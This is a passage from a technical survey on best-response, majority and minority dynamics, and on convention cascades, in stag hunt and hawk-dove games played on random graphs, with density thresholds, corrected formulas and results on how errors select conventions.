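A stronger bias has opposite effects on the threshold in the two kinds of game. Raising the payoff for a shared stag from 4 to 5 makes Λ = 3, so a blocking star needs three leaves and the threshold falls from 7.2 to 6.1. Lowering the injury penalty in the hawk-dove game from 6 to 5 makes Λ = 4. Hawks then lose less when they fight each other, so a centre can withstand four hawk connectors instead of two, and the threshold rises to 13.5.

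Both example games also produce exact payoff ties, so the tie rule matters. If tied players chose stag, a blocking star would need three leaves and the threshold would be 6.1. If tied players chose dove, the hawk-dove centre could withstand only one connector and the hawk-dove threshold would be 9.5. *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) uses a rule of this second kind, in which a player takes an action whenever at least a set number of its neighbours take the opposite one, whatever it did before. A small change in payoffs can have the same effect as changing the tie rule. A stag payoff of 4.01 lowers the threshold to 6.1, while 3.99 leaves it at 7.2.

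*Communities and competition in random networks* (Chellig, 2023) extends the unanimity results to three or more strategies for two special kinds of payoff matrix.

### A misprint in the critical window

If d differs from the threshold by a constant c, the number of blocking stars approaches a Poisson distribution, and the chance of unanimity is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem for coordination games gives the Poisson mean as e^((ℓ+1)c)/ℓ!, which is e^(3c)/2 for the stag hunt. This cannot be right, because the mean would increase with c and denser graphs would have more blocking stars, while the same theorem guarantees unanimity once d is far enough above the threshold.

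Substituting d = log n/(ℓ + 1) + log log n + c into the formula for the expected number gives the correct mean. The factor n · e^(−d(ℓ+1)) becomes e^(−(ℓ+1)c)/(log n)^(ℓ+1). For large n, d is close to log n/(ℓ + 1), so d^(ℓ+1) is close to (log n)^(ℓ+1)/(ℓ + 1)^(ℓ+1). The powers of log n cancel, which leaves

mean = e^(−(ℓ+1)c) / [ℓ! · (ℓ + 1)^(ℓ+1)]

For the stag hunt this is e^(−3c)/54, so the printed version has the wrong sign in the exponent and lacks a factor of 1/27. The hawk-dove mean should also be corrected, from e^(2c)/2 to e^(−2c)/16. These errors don't affect the thresholds, and the bound that Chellig and colleagues use above the threshold has the correct sign.

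The misprint matters when estimating the chance of unanimity near the threshold. At d = 6 with a million players, c is −1.23, and the expected number of stars is 0.01 by the printed mean, 0.74 by the corrected limit and 1.6 by the original formula. The original formula is the best choice here because a million players are still too few for the limit to be a good approximation.

If the mean number of stars is m, the bounds of Chellig and colleagues put the stag hunt's chance of unanimity between e^(−7m/8) and e^(−m/8), which is between 24 and 81 per cent at d = 6. Each star prevents unanimity with probability 1/4, so we can replace the bounds with the estimate e^(−m/4). This estimate is below 1 per cent at d = 5, about 66 per cent at d = 6 and about 98 per cent at d = 7.23.

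### Unanimous hawks, then unanimous doves

Above their threshold, hawk-dove players in the largest component eventually alternate between all playing hawk and all playing dove. From a half-and-half start, they all play hawk in the odd-numbered rounds. Chellig and colleagues show that the well-connected players follow the same cycle on sparser graphs.

Players earn an average of (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2 per game in this cycle, less than the 2/3 they would earn at the mixed equilibrium. Each player chooses the best reply to its neighbours' last moves, but by the time it acts, they have changed too.

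A player who noticed the pattern could do much better. Always playing hawk would earn an average of 1.5 per game, always playing dove would earn 1, and playing the opposite of the others each round would earn 2. The cycle is therefore a plausible prediction only if all players react at the same time and respond to the last round without learning from earlier ones.

### Updating one at a time

Any state at rest under simultaneous best response is also at rest when players update one at a time, because in both cases no player can gain by switching. *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (2022) makes this point for populations that mix coordinating and anti-coordinating players. The blocking stars in the stag hunt therefore survive under either update schedule. The schedule can still change which resting state a population reaches, and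 whether it reaches one at all.

On a dense enough graph, the order of updating makes little difference to the stag hunt. If more than a third of every player's neighbours hunt stag at the start, each player who updates will choose stag, because earlier updates can only have raised the share of stag hunters among that player's neighbours. Everyone hunts stag once each initial hare hunter has updated, which takes about 13 million single updates in a population of a million.

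Chellig and colleagues leave open whether one-at-a-time best response reaches unanimity on G(n,p) in general. In *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics on Binomial Random Graphs*, Mohan and Prałat (2023) settle a related case where the bias is in the players' initial beliefs instead of the payoffs. Players announce opinions one at a time and follow the majority of their neighbours' announcements. If there is no majority, they announce their private belief, which is more likely right than wrong. On connected graphs with p tending to zero, everyone ends up right with high probability. If p stays constant, the whole population can end up wrong because many players copy the first few announcements. Stag hunt players avoid this problem because everyone's strategy is visible from the start.

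In the hawk-dove game, players who update one at a time cannot get stuck in the cycle, because each switch raises V, the edge count introduced with the update rules, by at least 1. Each hawk-hawk edge adds −1 to V and each dove-dove edge adds −2, so V is never above zero. A million players with d = 10 have about 5 million edges. With a half-and-half start, about a quarter of these are hawk-hawk and a quarter are dove-dove, so V starts near −3.75 million and the population stops after at most about 3.75 million switches.

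When best-response updating stops, hawks make up at most two thirds of each hawk's neighbours and at least two thirds of each dove's. On a random graph with many neighbours per player, the average share of hawks among the neighbours of any large group is close to their share in the whole population. Hawks must then make up about two thirds of all players, as in the mixed equilibrium.

Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues (2023), in *The Minority Dynamics and the Power of Synchronicity*, prove an even sharper contrast between sequential and simultaneous updating for a related rule in a well-mixed population. Each updating player samples some of the others and adopts the rarer opinion in the sample, or the only opinion if the sample is unanimous. When players update one at a time, any lead tends to reverse, and the expected time to agreement can grow exponentially with the number of players,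 n. When all players update together, they overshoot by more and more until they all agree, within O((log n)²) rounds. The result for simultaneous updating requires samples of at least 185 · √(n log n) players and at most half the population, which is possible only with about two million players or more. Agreement is permanent under this rule, unlike in the hawk-dove cycle.

Results can be harder to interpret when only some players update in each round. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao, in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, show that if all players coordinate or all anti-coordinate, partly synchronous updating eventually leads to a state where nobody wants to switch, on any network. In a large population, though, the wait can be extremely long. Suppose a fresh random 90 per cent of players update each round in a large, well-mixed hawk-dove population.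 If half the players start as hawks, the share of hawks soon swings between about 91 and 9 per cent. The population can settle only after rare chance fluctuations bring the share close to two thirds, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the population size n.

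## Best response when neither equilibrium is favoured

At λ = 1, a half-and-half start puts the average player exactly on the threshold, so the argument for near-unanimity after one round fails. Lowering the payoff for a shared stag from 4 to 3 produces this case. Players then copy the majority of their neighbours and keep their strategy in a tie. Each player would earn 3 per game if everyone hunted stag and only 1 if everyone hunted hare, but this difference does not affect their best responses. From a random half-and-half start, stag and hare are equally likely to win.

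### How a chance lead grows

The lead is the number of stag hunters minus the number of hare hunters. If each player independently starts with either strategy with probability one half, the lead is a sum of n independent terms, each +1 or −1. It has mean 0 and standard deviation √n, so in a population of a million one side is typically ahead by about 1,000. The two sides are within 100 of each other in only about 8% of starts.

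Suppose stag leads by L players. A player with d neighbours then has on average dL/n more stag-hunting than hare-hunting neighbours, with a standard deviation of about √d. The lead therefore shifts this difference by about √d · L/n standard deviations and raises the player's chance of choosing stag in proportion. Over n players, the new lead is about √d · L. Since d is about np, the lead grows by a factor of about √(np) per round.

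If n = 1,000,000 and p = n^(−0.6), then d = 251 and √d ≈ 16. A lead of 1,000 becomes about 16,000 after one round and about 250,000 after two. A typical player then has 157 stag-hunting neighbours and 94 hare-hunting neighbours, so nearly everyone chooses stag in the next round.

These figures leave out constants, and the factor in the first round is closer to 0.8√d. In the second round, players face neighbours who have just responded to them. A player who starts on stag pushes some of its neighbours towards stag, which gives it a surplus of about 0.8√d stag-hunting neighbours one round later. This surplus is nearly as large as the chance variation, so even with no overall lead, about 79 per cent of players are back on their starting strategy after two rounds. Such players respond less to a lead, so the factor falls to about 0.58√d in the second round and 0.46√d in the third. In the example,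 the lead becomes about 13,000 and then 116,000, still enough to win.

A tiny payoff difference can outweigh the chance lead. In the example, about 25,000 players see a tie in the first round. If a shared stag pays 3.001, they all choose stag, which adds 25,000 to stag's lead. A typical chance lead produces only 13,000. The results below therefore apply to games in which the two strategies are exactly symmetric, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

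### The conjecture and the first density bounds

In *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs* (2014), Benjamini, Chan and colleagues conjectured that the mean degree d decides the outcome. If d grows without limit as n grows, however slowly, all but a vanishing share of players should end up on the same strategy. If d stays bounded, each strategy should keep about half of the players. They proved that when p is at least a large constant times n^(−1/2), the initial majority wins within four rounds with probability at least 0.4. In *Resolution of a conjecture on majority dynamics* (2019), Fountoulakis, Kang and Makai proved that this probability can be made as close to 1 as desired by choosing a large enough constant.

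Further progress required following the lead for more rounds. Kim and Tran (2022) explain in *A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs* that once the lead exceeds a constant times n/√d, the leading side wins wherever its players sit on the graph. In the example, n/√d is 63,000, which the lead passes in the second round. In general, a lead of √n grows to about √n · d^(j/2) after j rounds, which reaches n/√d if d is at least n^(1/(j+1)). A proof that controls only the first round therefore works down to p = n^(−1/2), and one that controls two rounds can reach p = n^(−2/3).

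In *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, Chakraborti, Kim and colleagues (2021) were the first to control two rounds. They compare an exactly even start with one in which about √n randomly chosen hare hunters have switched to stag. Because players copy majorities, this change can only add stag hunters in later rounds. After one round from the even start, slightly more than half of the players either have a stag-hunting majority around them or fall just short of one. The switched players indirectly give those who fall short enough extra stag-hunting neighbours to form a majority, so stag has a clear lead after the second round. Kim and Tran refined the argument, and in *A new bound in majority dynamics on random graphs*, Jaffe (2024) removed the remaining logarithm.

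| Result | p at least a constant times | Mean degree for a million players, with the constant set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Resolution of a conjecture on majority dynamics* | n^(−1/2) | 1,000 |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | n^(−3/5) · log n | 3,470 |
| Kim and Tran | n^(−2/3) · (log n)^(2/3) | 576 |
| Jaffe | n^(−2/3) | 100 |

For a million players, the bound with exponent 3/5 is weaker than the one with exponent 1/2, because log n is larger than n^(1/10) until n reaches about 3 × 10^15. The exponents describe very large populations, and the unspecified constants make it hard to apply any of these bounds to a particular population.

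### Following the strategy histories

Goel and Sah (2026), in *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, track the lead over any fixed number of rounds. They prove that for every fixed ε > 0, if np is at least n^ε, then with probability tending to 1 all players agree within a number of rounds that depends only on ε. For p close to n^(−θ), with θ between 1/2 and 1, the number of rounds is at most 2⌊1/(1 − θ)⌋ + 2. This bound is 6 rounds for θ = 0.6 and 22 for θ = 0.9.

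Goel and Sah had written a full proof for each fixed θ by August 2025. In September 2026, under their direction, the AI model GPT-6 Astra turned it into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable then helped prove and formalise a stronger version, in which one minimum population size works for every p from n^(−θ) to 1. The paper only sketches the stronger proof and leaves the details to the Lean version.

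The method sorts players by their strategy history. Counting the starting strategy, there are eight possible histories after two rounds, such as stag-hare-stag. A player's next move depends only on how many neighbours it has with each history. Goel and Sah therefore reveal these numbers and nothing else about the graph. Every graph that fits the numbers remains equally likely, which leaves some randomness for the next round. The method can therefore handle the dependence between a player and its neighbours that develops after a round or two and that stopped earlier proofs.

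The revealed numbers are interdependent. The number of edges counted from one class to another must equal the number counted in the opposite direction, and each player's history imposes inequalities. For example, a player who switched from hare to stag must have had more stag-hunting than hare-hunting neighbours at the time. Goel and Sah compare these numbers with independent binomial variables that satisfy the same inequalities, adjusting the edge probabilities slightly away from p so that the expected totals between classes match the actual ones. Known formulas for the number of graphs with a given list of degrees show that the comparison is accurate enough to repeat from round to round.

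For large d, the deviations of the binomial variables from their means, measured in units of √d, become Gaussian. This gives a recursion for the share of players with each history that does not depend on n or p. After the first two rounds, about 20 per cent of players have the history stag-hare-stag and about 5 per cent have stag-hare-hare. The shares are the same for stag-stag-stag and stag-stag-hare, respectively, and swapping stag and hare gives the remaining four. The 79 per cent mentioned above follows from these shares.

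We cannot work out the lead from the shares alone, because in the early rounds the error in the Gaussian approximation is larger than the lead. Goel and Sah remove most of this error by using the symmetry between the strategies. In a perfectly balanced process, the stag-hare-stag and hare-stag-hare classes contain equally many players, so they cancel when we subtract hare hunters from stag hunters. This leaves the effect of the initial lead on each class. Goel and Sah prove that this effect makes players slightly more likely to choose the leading strategy, whatever their history, so the gains add up across classes.

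Once the lead is large enough, histories no longer matter, and an argument from Chakraborti and colleagues completes the proof. Let M be the set of hare hunters before a round and U the set after it. Every player in U had at least half of its neighbours in M, so there are roughly d|U|/2 edges from U to M. If M contains at most a fifth of the population, we would expect at most d|U|/5. In a random graph, the number of edges between any two sets differs from its expected value by at most C · √(d|U||M|), where C is a constant. Even allowing for some variation in degrees, the excess is at least d|U|/4, so

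d|U|/4 ≤ C · √(d|U||M|), and therefore |U| ≤ 16C² · |M|/d

The minority thus shrinks by a factor proportional to d each round, so it disappears after a bounded number of rounds when d is at least n^ε.

### When a few players decide the outcome

In very dense graphs, far smaller leads can decide the outcome. Kim and Tran recount a series of results for p = 1/2. Tran and Vu started from an even split and showed that if six players change sides, their new side is likely to win however large the population is, which they called the "power of few". Berkowitz and Devlin reduced the number to three, and Sah and Sawhney reduced it to one, the "power of one".

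When p is constant, a single player can matter because even a tiny lead grows to order √(np), and so to order √n, in one round. The randomness of the graph also moves the first-round lead by order √n, in either direction. If Δ players change sides, their effect after one round is of order Δ√(np), which is at least comparable to this random variation only if Δ is at least of order p^(−1/2). Tran and Vu conjectured that this many players are also enough at lower densities, and Sah and Sawhney have confirmed it for p above (log n)^(−1/16), which is 0.85 for a million players.

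For smaller p, the proven requirements are much higher. The next table shows them for a million players with p = n^(−0.6) and unspecified constants set to 1.

| Result | Players who must change sides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Vu | 10/p | 40,000 |
| Kim and Tran | p^(−3/2) · n^(−1/2) · log n | 3,500 |
| Jaffe | the larger of p^(−1/2) · exp(√log(1/p)) and p^(−3/2) · n^(−1/2) | 1,100 |
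| Conjectured optimum | p^(−1/2) | 63 |

Goel and Sah's theorem does not narrow this gap because it assumes a lead of order √n. They note that smaller leads would require tighter control of the errors.

### Copying the minority

The hawk-dove game has λ = 1 when the penalty for injury is 8, twice the prize. Players then choose whichever strategy is rarer among their neighbours. Chellig and colleagues prove that if p is at least a large constant times n^(−1/2), then with probability as close to 1 as desired, the population becomes unanimous within four rounds and afterwards alternates between all hawk and all dove.

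The two rules are almost the same process, because swapping the names "hawk" and "dove" in every second round turns choosing the minority into choosing the majority. We should therefore expect a chance lead to grow in the same way, until everyone plays the initially rarer strategy in odd-numbered rounds and the initially more common one in even-numbered rounds. When λ was 2, by contrast, the payoffs determined the order, and hawk always came first.

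Ties are the exception, because a hawk that sees a tie stays a hawk but appears to switch after the renaming. Extra players on one side can then work against that side, so Chakraborti and colleagues' two-round comparison no longer applies directly. Goel and Sah's theorem also assumes that tied players keep their strategy under the majority rule. At d = 251, only about 2.5 per cent of players see a tie in the first round, and they are split almost evenly between the strategies. The results for sparser graphs seem likely to carry over, but the theorems for the majority rule do not prove this.

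### What remains open on sparser graphs

No one has yet proved that a half-and-half start leads to near-unanimity when d grows without limit but more slowly than every fixed power of n, as log n and (log n)² do. Kim and Tran expect complete unanimity as soon as d exceeds log n by a fixed percentage. When d is below log n, isolated players prevent complete unanimity, so at most nearly all players can agree.

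The outcome is easier to determine when the start is biased. Jaffe shows that on graphs above the connectivity threshold, stag wins with high probability if each player starts on stag with probability sufficiently above one half. When d is below n^(1/3), this excess over one half must be large compared with d^(−3/2), which is about 0.011 at d = 20.

The conjecture that each strategy keeps about half the players is also open for bounded d. Benjamini and colleagues prove that after some fixed number of rounds, nearly all players repeat what they did two rounds earlier, with the population still split about evenly. They cannot rule out that the few remaining players later set off a larger change. For random graphs in which everyone has exactly four neighbours, they prove that with high probability the players never all choose the same strategy if each starts with a given strategy with probability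 between 1/3 and 2/3.

Benjamini and colleagues also offer an alternative conjecture, which they consider equally reasonable, that agreement begins only when the graph stops looking like a tree around a typical player. Goel and Sah's theorem does not establish which conjecture is correct. When d is at least n^ε, a typical player lies on many cycles of some bounded length, so the graph is no longer tree-like. When d grows more slowly than every power of n, most players have no cycle within any fixed distance. The two conjectures therefore make different predictions in exactly the range that remains open.

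Goel and Sah's method stops there because the lead needs about log n/log d rounds to grow, and this number is no longer bounded. The number of history classes doubles with each round, and the proof shows that the lead grows by a positive multiple of √d in each fixed round but gives no positive lower limit on that multiple across all rounds. The multiples fall from 0.80 to 0.58 to 0.46, which suggests that this is more than a technical problem. With a million players and d = 20, a lead of 1,000 grows to about 19,000 after three rounds, whereas a factor of √d per round would give 89,000. The lead must reach something on the order of 224,000 before the minority collapses, and the growth estimate does not show whether it does.

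The case for near-unanimity in this range is based on the growth estimate, not simulations, and Benjamini and colleagues say their intuition is not very strong there. The conjecture would be hard to settle with simulations, because at realistic sizes slow growth in d looks like a small power of n. With a million players, for example, d = 17 is about n^0.2 but also about 1.2 · log n.

For one particular population, simulation is still the best method. With a million players and d = 20, each round requires going through only about 10 million edges. Goles and Olivos proved that the majority rule on any finite graph ends in a fixed state or a two-round cycle, so a run can stop as soon as the population matches its state two rounds earlier.

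## Whether a better convention spreads from a few players

If half of the players start out hunting stag and the random graph is dense enough, everyone hunts stag after a single round. But a new convention usually begins with far fewer followers. Suppose one player, or a small group, starts out hunting stag while everyone else hunts hare. All the players would earn more if they all hunted stag, but a player switches only when enough of its neighbours already have.

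### The share of neighbours needed

A hare hunter switches when the share of stag hunters among its neighbours exceeds λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the payoff skew. This threshold is called q in the literature on spreading. López-Pintado calls it the degree of risk dominance, because stag is risk-dominant exactly when q is below one half. In the running stag hunt example, q is 1/3. If the payoff from a shared stag is R instead of 4, then q = 1/(R − 1).

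Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked when a convention can spread by best response from a finite group to an infinite population. No network allows this if q is above one half, so a convention that is better but not risk-dominant cannot spread this way. Risk dominance alone is not sufficient. In the running stag hunt, two adjacent stag hunters on a ring convert everyone, because each player next to the group has one stag hunter among two neighbours, which is enough to make them switch. On a square lattice, a player next to the flat side of a block of stag hunters has only one among four, which is too few, so the block grows to fill the smallest rectangle that contains it and then stops.

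Morris found that conventions spread most easily where the number of players within k steps of a given player grows slowly with k. On a random graph, that number grows by a factor of about d with each step, so a player at the edge of a group of stag hunters has most of its neighbours outside the group, where everyone still hunts hare.

### The cascade condition

In a large sparse random graph, a hare hunter near the first stag hunter almost never has two stag-hunting neighbours at the start. So the convention can spread only through players whom a single neighbour can convert, which are those with at most K neighbours, where K is the largest whole number below 1/q. (This K is not the noise level of the logit rule.) *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (Lelarge, 2010) calls the largest connected group of these players the pivotal players.

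To see whether the spread continues, follow an edge from a stag hunter to a neighbour. In G(n,p), that neighbour has X further neighbours, where X is Poisson with mean d. It switches if X is at most K − 1, and it then exposes X more players to the new convention. The expected number of players exposed in this way is

Σ j · P(X = j), summed over j from 0 to K − 1, which equals d · P(X ≤ K − 2)

If this number is above 1, each exposure leads on average to more than one other, and the pivotal players form a giant component. If it is below 1, they form only small clusters and the spread dies out. The cascade condition is therefore

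d · P(X ≤ K − 2) > 1

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) derived the general form of this condition for any degree distribution and conjectured that large cascades require a giant component of easily converted players. Lelarge proved the conjecture. When the condition holds, permanently switching any one pivotal player converts a positive fraction of the population. When the inequality is reversed, switching a randomly chosen player converts only a vanishing fraction, as does switching any randomly chosen group that is itself a vanishing fraction of the population.

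| Payoff for a shared stag | q | K | Highest value of d · P(X ≤ K − 2) | Mean degrees that allow a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.37 | none |
| 4.5 | 0.286 | 3 | 0.84 | none |
| 5.5 | 0.222 | 4 | 1.37 | 1.11 to 3.86 |
| 6.5 | 0.182 | 5 | 1.94 | 1.02 to 5.76 |
| 7.5 | 0.154 | 6 | 2.54 | 1.00 to 7.48 |

The running stag hunt never cascades from one player, whatever the connection probability. With K = 2 the product is d · e^(−d), which peaks at 0.37. Players with at most two neighbours can form lines but not branches, and a line ends when it reaches a player with three or more. This argument does not depend on the Poisson distribution. Lelarge shows that no random graph with a given list of degrees and a giant component can have a cascade when q is above 1/3. On G(n,p) the limit is 1/4, so a cascade requires the payoff for a shared stag to be more than 5.

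Some of that difference comes from the unequal degrees. If everyone has exactly three neighbours, a payoff just above 4 is enough for one committed stag hunter to convert the whole population with high probability. On G(n,p) with a mean degree of 3, the payoff must be above 5, because many players have four or more neighbours.

### Too few connections and too many

With a payoff of 6.5, we can also work out how often a cascade starts and how far it goes. Let y be the chance that a neighbour of the first stag hunter belongs to the giant component of pivotal players. The neighbour must have at most K − 1 further neighbours, and at least one of these must lead on into the component:

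y = Σ P(X = j) · [1 − (1 − y)^j], summed over j from 1 to K − 1

A stag hunter placed at random has a Poisson number of neighbours, so it starts a cascade with probability 1 − e^(−dy). The table gives the values for a very large population in which the first stag hunter never switches back.

| Mean degree d | Pivotal players | Chance that one random player starts a cascade | Share hunting stag after a cascade |
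|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 54% | 55% | 58% |
| 3 | 79% | 87% | 94% |
| 5 | 37% | 70% | 99% |
| 5.7 | 4% | 11% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | no cascade |

When the graph is sparse, a lack of connections limits the spread of stag hunting. Below d = 1 the graph has no giant component. Just above 1 it has one, but the paths through it hardly branch, and a single well-connected player can block a path. When the graph is dense, nearly everyone is reachable, but few players switch in response to a single neighbour. At d = 6, more than half of the players have at least six neighbours, and one stag hunter among six is not enough to make a player switch.

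Cascades also differ in size between the two ends of the window. Watts found that cascades near the lower edge come in all sizes, with large ones progressively rarer. Near the upper edge they are either tiny or enormous, because a cascade that takes hold among the pivotal players soon gives others a second stag-hunting neighbour, and two are enough for anyone with up to ten neighbours. In Watts's 1,000 trials with 1,000 players and a mean degree of 6.14, one cascade reached the whole population and the others stayed small. Someone who saw only the first few hundred trials would probably have concluded that the old convention was secure.

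That mean degree lies slightly outside the window for a very large population, which shows how far a small network can depart from the large-population limit. With 10,000 players, Watts's simulated window differed slightly from the predicted one. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports cascades well inside the region where the theory predicts none. In a finite network, the convention can spread from one cluster of easily converted players to another.

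The upper edge is a serious obstacle when G(n,p) is dense enough to be connected. A random graph on a million vertices needs a mean degree of about 13.8 before it is likely to be connected, because with fewer edges some players are likely to remain isolated. At that density the cascade condition requires K = 11, so the payoff from a shared stag must exceed 12, which is three times the payoff in the running example. A ring, or a random graph where everyone has three neighbours, can be connected with far fewer edges, and a payoff of 4 or just above is then enough.

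Cascades occur more easily when thresholds differ from player to player. Watts found that varying thresholds around the same average widened the range of conditions under which cascades occur, because a player with a low threshold can switch when just one neighbour does and still have many others to influence.

### Who has to start

So far we have assumed that the first stag hunter always plays stag. If it also plays best response, it switches to hare because all its neighbours are hare hunters. When everyone updates at once, it switches in the same round that its neighbours switch to stag, and they can keep swapping strategies.

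Two players are enough to avoid this. If two neighbouring pivotal players both hunt stag, each is the one stag-hunting neighbour the other needs, so neither switches back. Lelarge proves that they convert at least as large a share of the population as a committed player would. Choosing pairs of neighbours at random also works, and takes fewer than two attempts on average over most of the window.

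The choice of player matters most near the ends of the range of d where cascades can occur. A committed stag hunter with k neighbours starts a cascade with probability 1 − (1 − y)^k. At d = 5.7, where y is 0.021, a random player starts one 11 per cent of the time, and a player with 15 neighbours does so 28 per cent of the time.

Outside the window, a cascade needs a starting group that is a fixed share of the population. Lelarge gives equations for its size and describes how small local cascades merge once the group passes a critical mass. By these equations, the critical mass for the running stag hunt at d = 10 is about 13 per cent of players, chosen at random and committed to stag, compared with 33 per cent in a well-mixed population. The critical mass is lower on the graph because some players happen to have several committed neighbours, switch early and help to convert others.

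For a particular graph and starting group, we can find the outcome by taking all players outside the group and repeatedly removing anyone who has less than two thirds of their neighbours among those who remain. The players left at the end keep hunting hare, and everyone removed switches to stag. The remaining players form a self-supporting group, which Morris called cohesive. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) shows that such groups are the same as the k-cores of graph theory once the edges have suitable weights. A k-core is the largest set of players who all have at least k neighbours within the set.

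### What small errors select

In the stag hunt we have been using as an example, players who always choose their best response without errors stay stuck hunting hare. Players who occasionally make mistakes can switch to stag, and in 1993 Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, worked out which convention such players end up with.

In a well-mixed population of 30 where everyone hunts hare and each player errs with a small probability ε whenever it updates, ten simultaneous errors make stag the better choice for the remaining hare hunters, since 10 out of 29 is more than a third. If everyone hunts stag, it takes 20 errors to make hare the better choice for the remaining stag hunters. These events have probabilities of order ε^10 and ε^20, so as ε shrinks, the second becomes far rarer than the first and the population spends almost all its time hunting stag. The all-stag state is called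 stochastically stable because the population still spends a positive share of its time in it as ε approaches zero.

Errors favour the risk-dominant convention, whether or not it is the better one, because it takes more errors to leave. In Miękisz's stag hunt, stag is the better choice only when more than three fifths of a player's opponents choose it, so leaving hare takes more errors than leaving stag. Errors therefore lead the population to hare, the worse convention, and would undo a successful switch to stag.

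Blume studied the same question on networks with the logit rule, under which a mistake is less likely the more it lowers the player's payoff. Let β be the inverse of the rule's noise level. For the stag hunt, let V be the number of hare-hare edges plus twice the number of stag-stag edges. When a player with s stag-hunting neighbours out of k switches from hare to stag, V and the player's payoff both change by 3s − k. If players update one at a time, the long-run probability of each state is therefore proportional to exp(βV).

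Every edge contributes 2 to V if all hunt stag and 1 if all hunt hare. A million players with d = 10 have about 5 million edges, so in the long run the all-stag state is e^(5,000,000β) times as likely as the all-hare state. *Potential games in volatile environments* (Staudigl, 2010) shows that in games where both players always receive the same payoff, play still concentrates on the states with the highest V when links form and break.

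*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) uses methods from statistical physics to show that full coordination remains stochastically stable on random graphs far outside the cascade window, where no small group could trigger it. But the number of other equilibria on these graphs grows exponentially with n, and many of them have little coordination. Populations with little noise can get trapped in them.

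### How long the switch takes

Long-run probabilities don't measure the waiting time for a switch to stag. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, calculate it from the lowest value of V that the population must pass through on the way. Suppose m players have switched to stag. Compared with the all-hare state, V has gained 1 for every edge inside the group and lost 1 for every edge leading out of it. If V falls as far as B below its starting value on the easiest route to stag, the waiting time grows like e^(βB) as noise becomes small.

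On a ring, m adjacent stag hunters have m − 1 edges inside the group and two leading out, so V differs from its starting value by m − 3. It falls by 2 when the first player switches, then rises with each further switch. As the group grows on a square lattice, V is lowest at three stag hunters, who have two edges inside the group and eight leading out. V returns to its starting value when they fill a three-by-three square, and adding further rows raises it.

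On a random graph where everyone has k neighbours, a small connected group is nearly always a tree. It has m − 1 edges inside and km − 2(m − 1) leading out, so V changes by

(m − 1) − [km − 2(m − 1)] = −(k − 3)m − 3

If k is at least 4, V keeps falling as the group grows. V can recover only once the group's branches start to meet, which happens when the group reaches a fixed fraction of the population.

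| Network, running stag hunt | Drop in V on the easiest route to stag |
|---|---|
| Ring | 2 |
| Square lattice | 6 |
| Random graph, everyone has k ≥ 4 neighbours | at least proportional to n |
| Complete graph | about n²/6 |

The drop on the ring and the lattice does not depend on the size of the population. In 1993, Ellison had found the same contrast between rings, where players interact with those nearby, and the complete graph. He concluded that evolutionary forces can determine the outcome when interaction is local, but that history determines it when everyone interacts with everyone. Montanari and Saberi's result shows that having few neighbours does not by itself make the switch fast. A random graph in which each player has four neighbours is as sparse as the square lattice, yet its waiting time is exponential in n. On the lattice, a player's neighbours share other neighbours, so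 a small block of stag hunters can support itself.

The theorem covers random graphs in which all vertices have the same degree. G(n,p) also has a well-connected core once d is moderately large, so the same obstacle should appear there.

### When errors are common

Montanari and Saberi let the noise tend to zero on a given graph, but Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, hold it fixed and reach a very different conclusion. They define the payoff gain as the ratio of the two payoff differences, minus 1, so the gain in the running stag hunt is 2/1 − 1 = 1. If the gain exceeds 0.83 and a player surrounded by hare hunters still picks stag at least 5 per cent of the time, the expected wait until half the population hunts stag has the same upper limit on every graph without isolated players, whatever its size. On graphs with unequal degrees, each player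 counts towards that half in proportion to its degree.

The running stag hunt just qualifies. If a share x of a player's neighbours hunt stag, the player picks stag with probability

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(1 − 3x)))

where β = log 19 gives the 5 per cent error rate. In a well-mixed population, the share of stag hunters rises whenever f(x) is above x. At x = 0.1, f(x) is 0.113, so the share rises, though slowly. With an error rate of 1 per cent, f(0.1) is only 0.04. The share then falls back to about 1 per cent, and a large well-mixed population must wait for a very rare fluctuation.

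On a network, players respond differently depending on how many of their neighbours hunt stag, and the stag hunters may be arranged unfavourably. Kreindler and Young therefore replace f with the highest convex curve that lies nowhere above it. The players' average response cannot fall below this curve, however the stag hunters are arranged. If the curve's value at x = 1/2 exceeds one half by μ, the expected wait is at most 1/μ revisions per player, or 0.42/μ if everyone has the same degree. For the running stag hunt with 5 per cent errors, μ is 0.0055, so the expected wait is at most about 180 revisions per player on any graph and 76 on one with equal degrees.

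Kreindler and Young consider a communication technology twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week and initially make the best choice nine times out of ten, the technology is widely adopted within seven months on any network. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) later proved a similar limit on the time needed to reach any given share of adopters. Their result also covers directed networks, where one player may respond to another who does not respond in turn.

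The two results are compatible. With a 5 per cent error rate, about one revision in twenty produces a new stag hunter even where nobody nearby hunts stag. The convention therefore keeps starting afresh throughout the population and does not have to spread from a few players.

The disagreement that matters in practice is over how errors depend on the number of neighbours. In Kreindler and Young's model, a player's error rate depends only on the share of its neighbours who hunt stag. They justify this by assuming that a random shock to a player's payoff affects all its games in a period equally. Montanari and Saberi apply the logit rule to the summed payoff, so a player with more neighbours has more to lose from a mistake and makes fewer mistakes. If the noise level gives a player with one hare-hunting neighbour a 5 per cent error rate, a player with ten such neighbours would try stag less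 than once in a trillion revisions.

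## How large a benefit cooperation needs under weak selection

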